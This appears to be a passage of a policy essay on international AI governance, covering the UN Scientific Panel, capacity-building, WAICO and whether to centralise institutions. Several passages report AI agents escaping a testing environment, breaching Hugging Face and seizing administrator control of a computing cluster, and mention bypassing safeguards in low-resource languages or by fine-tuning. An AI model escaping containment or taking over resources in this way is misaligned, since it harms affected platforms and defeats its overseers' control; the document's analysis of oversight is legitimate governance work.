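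The next day the UN chief told the Security Council that states should agree on common baselines for frontier AI systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks. He compared AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, which people trust because governments hold the manufacturers to account (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). In September he had dismissed voluntary pauses that are "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied" (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

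A body that only reviewed national audits might satisfy Guterres, who did not say that the oversight had to come from inspectors. Secure chip meters will not exist by his deadline, so any framework would have to rely on visits, cloud records and electricity data. The timing suits the UN's calendar, because the second Global Dialogue falls within the year. But the deadline will fall to his successor, because Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026.

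A vote in the same week showed how divided governments are. A General Assembly committee approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, after objections from the United States and the European Union, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). EconoTimes reported 47 abstentions, while the Russian state agency Sputnik reported 42. The draft affirms the UN's role in discussions of non-military AI and, according to Sputnik's *尽管西方反对，俄罗斯仍在联合国推动通过一项人工智能决议* (2026), calls for developing countries to have more access to the technology. It contains nothing as demanding as inspections. Russia wrote the draft, which probably lost it some Western votes, so the result is weaker evidence of governments' views on oversight than the numbers suggest. The full General Assembly is due to consider the text in December.

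The US government opposes global controls on AI. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, urged countries to see AI as an opportunity and to form partnerships among free-market economies, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). American officials rejected international controls again at a UN Security Council meeting in September, where executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face also spoke. China called for shared global governance at the same meeting, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

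China is not opposed to international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). This position is easy to hold while the United States blocks any agreement, and it does not mean China would let foreign inspectors into its data centres. However, some Chinese researchers are working on verification with Western colleagues. Their paper *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published on 24 November, explores how far the two countries could check each other's commitments on AI safety.

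The companies are divided too. In September, according to AFP, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk called for AI development to slow down. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia want to continue without slowing down. At a meeting with Trump, a group of American technology executives agreed to a voluntary code of conduct on safety, but this gives a company little assurance that its rivals will also slow down.

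Huang's position matters most for verification, because Nvidia designs many of the chips that would have to carry meters. The US government could require meters by law or make them a condition of export licences. Meters would let it check what foreign buyers did with American chips, which might appeal even to an administration that rejects global governance. Other countries would be more likely to accept the meters if an international body could read them and American data centres had to use them too.

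## Adding access and capacity for countries without frontier AI

Standards and inspections would mostly limit what AI developers can do. Most countries have no frontier developers, and many of their governments would prefer the "plus" to be help. They want affordable access to advanced AI and the capacity to apply it, meaning the computers, skilled people and institutions to adapt AI to local needs and judge whether it is safe.

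### Why governments rank capacity first

In written submissions before the first Global Dialogue in Geneva, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, according to Tanner and colleagues. Most other groups put safety first.

One likely reason is that few countries have much computing power. The United States and China together have 90% of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters, according to the UN Scientific Panel. A government elsewhere gains little from rules on large training runs if nobody in its territory could start one. It could also be harmed by relying on foreign systems it cannot audit, a risk the Panel raised, according to The Next Web (2026).

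These governments have also had little say in the rules. The United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 report that proposed the Panel, found that 118 countries belonged to none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, while seven countries belonged to all of them. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports António Guterres's remark that 111 of the countries in Geneva had never taken part in any discussion on AI.

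The ranking is consistent with governments caring about safety, because a country needs capacity to protect itself from AI made elsewhere. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said that many countries cannot test foreign models or prepare for incidents such as cyberattacks. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports his figures of 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income countries.

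Some of these governments' demands are for oversight that they would run themselves. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a frontier company's models in an emergency. According to allAfrica, she said this had to be "a condition of the sale".

### The Frontier AI Collaborative

Ho and colleagues gave this addition its most detailed design in 2023. Their Frontier AI Collaborative would be a partnership between governments and companies that buys or develops AI for people whom the market serves badly. They give three reasons why the market might fail these people:

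- Private developers may build systems that lack the right languages or work poorly in local conditions.
- They may charge more than poorer countries can pay.
- They may restrict access to a model's inner workings to protect their secrets, which prevents others from adapting it.

The precedents come from global health. Gavi funds vaccination in poorer countries, and the Global Fund pays for work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. Both get most of their money from governments. Gavi also uses advance market commitments, in which donors promise to buy a product if a company develops one that meets their requirements.

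The same method could work for AI. Suppose donors offered $10 million for software that translates medical instructions into Tigrinya, a language in which existing software had mistranslated "antibiotics" as "insecticides". Native speakers would write a test, and donors would pay only if a product passed it. Developers would then have a reason to serve a language they might otherwise ignore.

A child may need only a few doses of a vaccine, but AI has continuing costs. A clinic that uses translation software, for example, needs electricity, an internet connection and technical support for as long as it uses the software. Ho and colleagues accept that poor countries face obstacles much more fundamental than lack of access, and they doubt that the Collaborative would help them more than other kinds of development spending.

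Member states and development programmes would fund the Collaborative, which would spend some of the money on access to frontier developers' models. Five of the paper's eleven authors worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, as employees or contractors, so the Collaborative might have paid their employers. This is a reason to have someone else negotiate the prices, but it does not weaken the case for serving neglected languages.

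### The UN's fund and network, and the Bridgetown summit

*Governing AI for Humanity* also proposed a global fund for AI and a network for developing capacity. Both have moved more slowly than the Panel and the Global Dialogue.

The network would link national centres to share training and expertise. In July 2026 Guterres said that more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres for it, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). He also promised to present recommendations for the fund soon. Four months later he was still describing the fund as a proposal.

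He did so on 23 November at an AI safety summit in Bridgetown hosted by the UN and Barbados, where he also called for a framework to manage AI risk. About 150 people were due to take part, in person or online, and one session dealt with access and languages. The organisers did not plan a negotiated outcome. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that the summit issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South.

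Participants also proposed regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run most AI models. Governments, businesses and philanthropies would work together to give every country a basic level of computing power. Sharing makes sense because a small country might need a large cluster for only a few weeks a year. If ten countries shared a pool equally, each could use all of it for about 36 days a year.

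Companies may be more willing to fund access than oversight, because access brings them customers. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the summit that AI needed to spread faster in the Global South. He sits on the AI for Good Global Commission, which brings together heads of state, UN officials and executives from companies such as Amazon, Anthropic and Nvidia. According to Tanner and colleagues, the commission's priority is to help the 2.2 billion people who are still offline. A pool of GPUs would do little for them until they had an internet connection.

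### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has moved faster than the UN. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, at a ceremony Guterres attended. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes an independent intergovernmental body, based in Shanghai and meant to promote cooperation and make AI "beneficial, safe and fair".

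WAICO's first signatories included Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan. China Central Television reported that Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam also signed at the end of July. The Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress approved ratification on 6 November, making China the first member to ratify. By then WAICO had 38 founding members, according to Xinhua, and China was still working to get it functioning.

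A week after the first signing, participants in a closed discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues called WAICO more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. They said that no Western country and few African ones had joined. No Western country had, but Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, counted ten African countries among the original 29, and at least three more have signed since.

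Their complaint about commitments is more convincing. China's most specific offer is Xi Jinping's pledge of 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years, reported in China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). That would be seven or eight places a year for each of the 134 countries in the UN's developing-country bloc, if spread evenly. Participants in the discussion suggested that China had done more to build capacity by releasing AI models that anyone can download. Countries can use those models without joining WAICO.

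Joining may still be worthwhile because it demands little of a country and could put it first in line for later help. Ethiopia's technology ministry said that membership reflected its commitment to AI and strengthened its partnerships (Addamah, 2026, *Ethiopia Joins World AI Cooperation Organization as Founding Member*). A government can also keep its options open by joining more than one initiative. Kazakhstan signed the WAICO agreement three weeks after it joined Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths.

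Pax Silica had 24 signatories by the end of June, but it offers limited help with capacity. The US government plans to fund three projects at $1 million to $50 million each, beginning with a system to speed up and track shipments through Panama's ports. After the US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5, many signatories mainly wanted to know whether they would keep their access to American models.

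| Scheme | Who would pay | Who would receive | Commitments by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Member states and development programmes | Countries and groups the market serves badly | None; it is a research proposal |
| UN global fund | Not settled | Developing countries | None announced at Bridgetown |
| UN capacity network | Not settled | Countries with centres in the network | More than 20 countries have nominated centres |
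| Regional GPU pools | Governments, businesses and philanthropies | Countries with little computing power | None announced at Bridgetown |
| WAICO | Not settled publicly | Members, mainly in the Global South | 5,000 training places, which China pledged separately |

### Access in exchange for safety rules

Ho and colleagues suggest a bargain for AI similar to the nuclear one, in which countries accept inspections in exchange for civil nuclear technology. Countries could join the Collaborative and use its technology if they agreed to regulate AI more strictly or limit its military use. They present this as one of their more speculative ideas.

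Countries without frontier AI have something to offer in such a deal. A developer that faces strict rules at home might train its next model in a country without any, so safety rules work better if potential host countries adopt them too. The certification scheme that Trager and colleagues proposed would also become more powerful with each new member.

But this kind of bargain works only if the help is hard to get elsewhere. Few countries could export nuclear reactors and fuel in the 1970s, and the main exporters agreed on common conditions for their sales. In AI, the United States and China compete for partners, and anyone can download a capable model. A government asked to accept inspections in return for access could reasonably decide that it already has enough.

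Guaranteed access would be a more attractive offer. Ho and colleagues mention the International Atomic Energy Agency's fuel bank, a reserve of reactor fuel that a country can buy from if its normal supply fails. An AI equivalent could keep a hospital's or a tax office's systems running if a supplier, or the supplier's government, withdrew the model they depended on. The anxiety over Fable 5 suggests many governments would value such a guarantee.

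Offering access and capacity could bring many other countries into a system of safety rules. But even a generous offer would give the United States and China no new reason to accept limits on themselves, because they already have frontier AI and would be the main suppliers.

### Whether access spreads dangerous capabilities

Sharing nuclear technology also carried a risk of misuse. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Ho and colleagues see a similar risk in AI, since a model that can find and fix security flaws in a power grid could also help someone attack one. They suggest excluding states likely to use the technology for non-peaceful purposes, or admitting only states that accept the safety rules.

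The form of access matters as much as the choice of recipients. If people use a model over the internet, its owner can watch for misuse and cut off anyone who breaks the rules. But this leaves the recipient dependent on a foreign company, which many governments want to avoid. A country with its own copy of the model is more independent, but nobody can take the copy back.

Sharing computing power carries less risk than sharing frontier models. A regional pool of 1,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would need about 290 days of uninterrupted work to reach 10^25 operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, and nearly eight years to reach 10^26. The pool would be useful for testing models and adapting them to local languages, but much too slow for training a frontier model.

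The computing pool could still be misused. Fine-tuning needs so little computing that in under three days someone could use the pool to strip the safeguards from a downloaded model trained with 10^25 operations. The pool's operators would therefore need to know who their users were and what they were doing, as cloud providers would under several verification proposals.

Other kinds of help involve even less danger. For example, a tool that recognises crop diseases is of little use to someone planning a cyberattack. In November the UN Scientific Panel published a brief on capacity-building, which the UN Innovation Network summarises in its *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*. The panel found that countries can benefit from AI without developing frontier models, and that applications for specific tasks in health and agriculture already have documented benefits.

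Some capacity work would make AI safer for everyone. The Panel found that models' safety protections are easier to bypass in some languages for which developers have little data. Someone who does not speak such a language could exploit this with translation software. Native speakers who test models in their own language can find these gaps, and developers can then close them.

### Competition for money and attention

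Capacity-building could also take money from risk assessment. Both depend on many of the same governments and foundations, and UN agencies already compete for shrinking donor funds. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, the pool of 1,000 chips would cost $30 million, excluding electricity and staff. The same sum would cover the computing costs of 75 investigations like the one METR carried out at OpenAI.

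There is little evidence so far that capacity work has diverted money from assessment. The UN fund has not started, and a donor that wants to pay for GPUs or training may have no interest in paying for a report. The danger would be greater if both activities shared a budget, because most governments rank capacity first and would probably vote to spend the money on it.

The Panel's time is also limited, and its mandate already includes informing capacity-building (South Centre, 2026). The November brief took up some of that time, but its finding about weak safeguards belongs in any assessment of risk. A capacity fund could encourage more work that serves both capacity-building and risk assessment by reserving part of each grant for testing. A region that received GPUs could then also pay native speakers to test models on those GPUs, and the Panel could cite the results.

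## One institution or several

A capacity fund could pay for tests that the UN Scientific Panel later cites without the two sharing a budget or a board. Sharing them would save some money on staff and meetings. But several of the proposed additions would make a scientific panel worse at its own job if it took them on.

### Where the functions conflict

Inspection is the hardest function to combine with assessment. Companies sometimes give outsiders information that no law requires, as four developers did for METR's Frontier Risk Report. If the panel's staff could also fine a company or stop a training run, the company's lawyers would tell it to hand over only what the law requires. An inspector could demand more, but only if they knew what to ask for. In June 2026, for example, no inspector would have known to ask three developers whether their models had hacked real systems during testing.

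The UN Scientific Panel currently has no special access to company data, so the conflict would do it little harm. It would matter more if companies came to trust the Panel. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) suggests putting trusted intermediaries between companies and scientists. An intermediary would collect test results, usage statistics and observed effects, and combine or anonymise anything sensitive before passing it on. AI safety institutes could do this, though an institute with regulatory powers, such as the EU's AI Office, may have a different relationship with companies.

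Another problem is that setting rules gives governments a reason to control what the scientists write. Governments care about the wording of an assessment even when no rule depends on it. Ireland's adviser on the interim International AI Safety Report, for example, recorded a concern that its tone was "excessively negative".

The UN's committee on atomic radiation has largely avoided such control. According to Pouget and colleagues, governments commission its reports, supply data and review drafts, but they do not approve the text. This arrangement depends partly on the committee's narrow role, since it sets no standards and does not address the economic benefits of nuclear technology. It also depends on fairly stable science and a small membership. The UN Scientific Panel sets no standards either, but its mandate includes AI's benefits, which gives governments and companies one more reason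 to care about its conclusions.

Wide membership makes rules more effective but slows negotiations. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) compares two rounds of trade talks. In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to agree on tariff cuts of 26%. In the round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on cuts of 38%. The later round also covered services and intellectual property, so its larger membership explains only part of the delay. Still, a crisis board cannot work like a trade round, because it may have to act within hours. An inspection treaty needs many members, since one with few would leave most data centres unexamined.

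Collecting incident reports fits best with assessment. The United Nations already calls the Panel an "early-warning system and evidence engine", and companies have little new reason to hide their failures if the staff who collect the reports cannot punish anyone. They would have more reason if those staff also passed the reports to a regulator.

### The Carnegie and Oxford plan

Even assessment may be too much for one body. Pouget and colleagues' paper came out of a July 2024 workshop that the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford's AI Governance Initiative held for experts on AI and international relations. The workshop followed the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The paper appeared the next month under 24 names, with a note that authors did not necessarily agree with every point, so it shows what a group of specialists found plausible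 but not where they disagreed.

At the time, the UK-led International AI Safety Report had only a one-year mandate, and governments were still negotiating the Global Digital Compact, which would commit them to a UN panel. The paper discussed how the report and the panel should fit together.

According to Pouget and colleagues, an ideal assessment would come out at least once a year, cover every important issue, use current data and be accepted by governments everywhere. They thought no single process could do all this. A report only on the risks of advanced AI would frustrate China, France, poorer countries and others that worry more about missing its benefits. A broader report would take longer, and Britain or the United States might complain that it diluted the discussion of risk. Independent scientists could work quickly and describe uncertain futures, but governments more readily accept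 findings they have helped to write.

The paper therefore recommended two reports. The UN would produce one of them every few years, with governments closely involved, as at the IPCC. It would cover benefits as well as risks, and officials who worked on the text together would build relationships and become more willing to act. Pouget and colleagues admitted that this might be too ambitious, because similar bodies had not matched the IPCC's influence.

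Independent academics would write the other report at least once a year and limit it to the risks of advanced AI. Governments might endorse the questions, but the academics would control the answers. The report would need a permanent home, and Pouget and colleagues rated three candidates on competence, independence, inclusiveness and resistance to political and commercial disputes:

- The OECD was the most competent, since it already publishes expert reports every year. But its 38 mostly wealthy member governments decide by consensus, and China is not one of them.
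- The International Science Council, a non-governmental body that coordinates scientific organisations, was the most independent and the most inclusive. Its weakness was that it often depends on funding for individual projects.
- The network of AI safety institutes had the least risk of serious internal disputes, but also the narrowest membership.

They advised against having the UN run both reports, because it lacked the technical depth and the political report could compromise the independent one. But if only one report were possible, they thought a UN-led scientific report would probably be the most viable.

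The two reports would stay connected. The UN could formally request the annual report as an input to its own, and the two teams could share advisers or staff. But the annual report should not have to wait for the UN. The UN also should not use it as its only source on advanced AI, because governments that had little part in the annual report might then reject the UN's report too.

### What governments built instead

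The world now has two assessments, as the plan recommended, but governments did not create the slower one.

| | UN report in the plan | UN Scientific Panel | Annual report in the plan | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle | Several years | One year | One year or less | About one year, with updates |
| Scope | Risks and benefits of AI | Risks and benefits of non-military AI | Risks of advanced AI | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI |
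| Who controls the text | Scientists and governments together | 40 experts | Independent academics | The chair and writers |
| Home | The UN | The UN | A permanent international host | A UK government institute and a Montreal research institute |

The Safety Report is close to the plan, especially since its writers narrowed its scope in 2026, but none of the three candidates has become its host. Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025) credits the UK's science department with supporting the first edition, and a UK government institute still shares the secretariat. The report could therefore be at risk if the UK government's priorities change.

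The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is much further from the plan. Pouget and colleagues had warned that a scientist-led UN process might dilute the discussion of AI's risks and lose the legitimacy that government involvement brings. The Panel has not diluted that discussion so far. It devoted its first brief to loss of control, and suggested that AI safety may now concern states' shared security as well as company management. It published the brief about two months after the Hugging Face breach, faster than a process with a cycle of several years could have.

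The warning about legitimacy looks sounder. Governments appointed the Panel's members by a large majority, but no government has had to accept any of its findings. Both existing assessments are now expert-led annual reports that do not go through government approval.

That gap was probably unavoidable in 2025. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the Global North opposed even a "tenuous link" between governments and the Panel, so it was very unlikely to agree to line-by-line approval. If the consultations before the 2027 Global Dialogue lead to serious negotiations, a slower, state-approved report could still follow and draw on the two annual reports.

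### The case for and against one central body

The question of whether to have one body or several predates the Panel. Cihon and colleagues recount that Canada and France proposed an International Panel on AI in 2018, but the United States blocked it at the G7 and negotiations moved to the OECD. They use this case and older ones to ask whether one global institution should coordinate, oversee or regulate a whole set of AI issues.

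A central body has more power and can prevent its parts from working against each other. The World Trade Organization is so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. Environmental agreements have no central body. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but are potent greenhouse gases, and governments took almost three decades to agree on a correction. A similar conflict could arise with AI if a capacity fund distributed models that a separate standards body wanted to restrict.

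One body is also easier to deal with. A small country may be unable to send informed officials to all of the Global Dialogue, the OECD, the AI summits and the World AI Cooperation Organization. AI experts are scarce too, and several bodies would compete to hire them.

Central bodies are slow to create and hard to change. They give lobbyists a single target, and one public failure could discredit all their functions. Dividing the functions among several bodies does not stop lobbying, however, because the richest governments and companies can afford to send people to every meeting.

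Cihon and colleagues also describe a choice between strict rules for a few members and weak rules for many. Negotiators of the Paris Agreement kept legal obligations few so that the US president could join without the Senate's consent, and the United States later left anyway. A central AI body would probably face the same choice. Separate agreements could let a major power join only the parts it accepts. The United States, for instance, rejects global governance of AI but has agreed to set up an incident channel with China.

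Having several bodies lets governments choose the one that suits them, which can help or hurt. Rich countries moved talks on intellectual property from one UN body to another and then to the World Trade Organization, over developing countries' protests. But campaigners against landmines got a treaty banning them by leaving a UN forum where talks had stalled.

The paper concludes that a well-designed central body with a coherent set of issues could be better than a patchwork of institutions, but that a bad one could be "a fate worse than fragmentation" because it would block better attempts. Its historical cases show that each effect is possible but do not show how large it is, so they cannot settle how much an AI body should do.

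Cihon and colleagues suggest watching, for now, whether the existing bodies contradict each other, cooperate, and fill gaps without being told to. The results so far are mixed. The two assessments have divided up their subjects sensibly, and the bodies have so little power that they have few chances to contradict each other. But serious gaps remain. For example, in July 2026 no international body was responsible for finding out whose agents had broken into Hugging Face.

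### Why strong new institutions are unlikely

In *Global AI governance* (2024), Roberts, Hine and colleagues propose filling such gaps mainly through existing institutions. They doubt that governments will create strong new ones. There is no world government to enforce promises between states, and states are especially wary of cooperating on AI because they see it as a source of economic and military advantage. At the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI, in 2023, a Chinese delegate said that US export controls undermined the prospects for cooperation.

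International institutions can reduce this distrust, but many of them work badly. Far more countries take part now than when governments founded the main institutions, the problems are more complex, and newer bodies often have overlapping mandates. Roberts and colleagues add that an "IAEA for AI" would need unprecedented powers, including access to private companies' work. Their argument that AI lacks the physical bottlenecks of nuclear technology is less convincing, since very few factories can make advanced chips.

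The article was doubtful even about an IPCC for AI, because the IPCC grew out of decades of cooperation among climate scientists. The UN created its Panel the following year, and 29 countries signed up to the World AI Cooperation Organization in 2026. New institutions have therefore been easier to start than the article suggested. But neither body can give orders to a company or a state, and the article's argument remains strong for institutions that could.

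Roberts and colleagues want existing bodies to share information, agree on who does what and settle conflicts, using expert evidence to align around common goals. They propose the OECD as a stopgap source of guidance on AI's economic and social effects. The G20 could give the OECD specific tasks, as it did on international tax, so that countries outside the OECD would take the results more seriously.

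Their main precedent is climate policy, which came to rely more on action by many governments, cities and companies after the 2009 Copenhagen summit failed to produce a strong global agreement. That approach allowed progress without a central authority, but emissions policy still falls far short of what scientists say is needed. Voluntary cooperation may be even less adequate for a danger that a single company can create.

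The OECD's record of the July breach shows that existing bodies need substantial investment. *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) is an entry in the OECD's public incident monitor, dated a week after OpenAI admitted responsibility. An AI system wrote the summary. The entry names the system involved as ChatGPT, OpenAI's consumer chatbot, although most of the agents ran on a separate research model. A useful incident centre would need investigators who could correct such details and find information that has not reached the news.

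### Borrowing parts from several models

Hausenloy and Dennis (2023), in *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*, a United Nations University working paper, warn against copying any institution whole. They examined four:

- The IAEA can verify compliance only against clear standards, which AI does not yet have. Its coordinated research projects take at least one to two years to produce results.
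- CERN lets countries share expensive equipment, but it has never stopped anyone from building another accelerator. A laboratory like it would not by itself limit dangerous development.
- The International Civil Aviation Organization respects national regulators, but takes about two years on average to adopt a new standard. If the length of tasks AI can do doubles every four to seven months, it would grow between 11-fold and 64-fold in that time.
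- The IPCC was the most promising first step, and a cheap one, with a proposed budget of about $6 million for 2022. But governments can water down its conclusions, and an AI version would depend on companies that disclose little.

Hausenloy and Dennis recommended that the UN build consensus and shared norms and leave technical regulation to others, because it had little technical expertise and no authority over private developers. The UN has roughly done this with the Panel and the Global Dialogue. Hausenloy and Dennis also gave the sensible advice to combine parts of several models, but they did not settle which parts belong together. The 2024 paper answered that question only for assessment. Claire Dennis was a lead author of both papers, so they do not independently support each other. Matthijs Maas, who co-wrote the 2020 paper on centralisation, also worked on the 2024 paper.

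### The additions compared

The July breach is a rough test of what each addition could do. According to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, Hugging Face locked out the last agents on 13 July, but OpenAI did not discover the problem until 19 July. In between, agents in a separate evaluation found access keys that the attackers had left behind and used them to take administrator control of one of OpenAI's computing clusters. Tracing the attack to OpenAI on 13 July might have prevented the takeover. Most of the additions could have helped only before or after the attack.

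Some of the proposed additions have the same supporters. At the Bridgetown summit in November, António Guterres asked for independent ways to evaluate powerful systems and for more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua. A speaker at the Geneva Dialogue wanted countries to make their incident reports compatible and move towards recognising each other's tests, audits and certificates before the 2027 session, according to a United Nations transcript.

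The same backers can support several separate institutions. The General Assembly created the Panel and the Global Dialogue in one resolution, yet the Dialogue cannot edit the Panel's findings. Other additions could also come under the General Assembly and keep separate staff, budgets and powers. An incident database is the easiest addition to put inside the Panel. Government approval could also be added there, but it would slow the Panel's work.

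In the table, an asterisk marks an inference. Cells without one restate published designs, arguments or positions.

| Addition | What it would have contributed in July 2026 | Authority it needs | Who supports it | Who resists it | Can it share a body with the panel? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government role in the panel | Nothing during the breach; approval would have delayed the September brief* | A new General Assembly resolution* | Developing countries, which wanted a limited link | The Global North | Yes, as at the IPCC, but reports would take longer |
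| Incident reports | A chance to trace the attack to OpenAI before 19 July* | None if voluntary; national law if compulsory* | Guterres; the OECD | Companies that fear lawsuits* | Yes for a database, no for a response centre* |
| Model testing | Warning of weak security, if testers could examine internal evaluations* | National laws that guarantee access | Guterres; Kalkar and colleagues | Companies that want to control what testers publish* | No, because the panel would have to judge its own tests* |
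| Joint research | Nothing at the time; perhaps safer training methods later* | Funding, and developers' consent to use their models | Ho and colleagues | Frazier, who doubts that CERN's model fits AI | No, because the panel would have its own results to defend |
| Standards and certification | A duty to secure internal evaluations properly* | National law, which trade restrictions could reinforce | Guterres; the Paris Call's signatories, for common standards | The US government, if the rules are global | No, because experts need a buffer from policymakers |
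| Verification and enforcement | Little, because inspectors would mainly watch large training runs* | A treaty, and national powers to stop a run | The scientists who met in Venice | The US government | No, because companies would volunteer less* |
| Crisis response | A same-day request for every developer to check its agents* | Little for warnings; strong national powers for shutdowns | Eurasia Group | Governments that fear a foreign off-switch* | No, because it must act within hours* |
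| Access and capacity | Nothing at OpenAI; better defences for victims in poorer countries* | Money more than legal power* | Developing countries; China | Donors who would have to pay* | Possibly, but only with a separate budget* |
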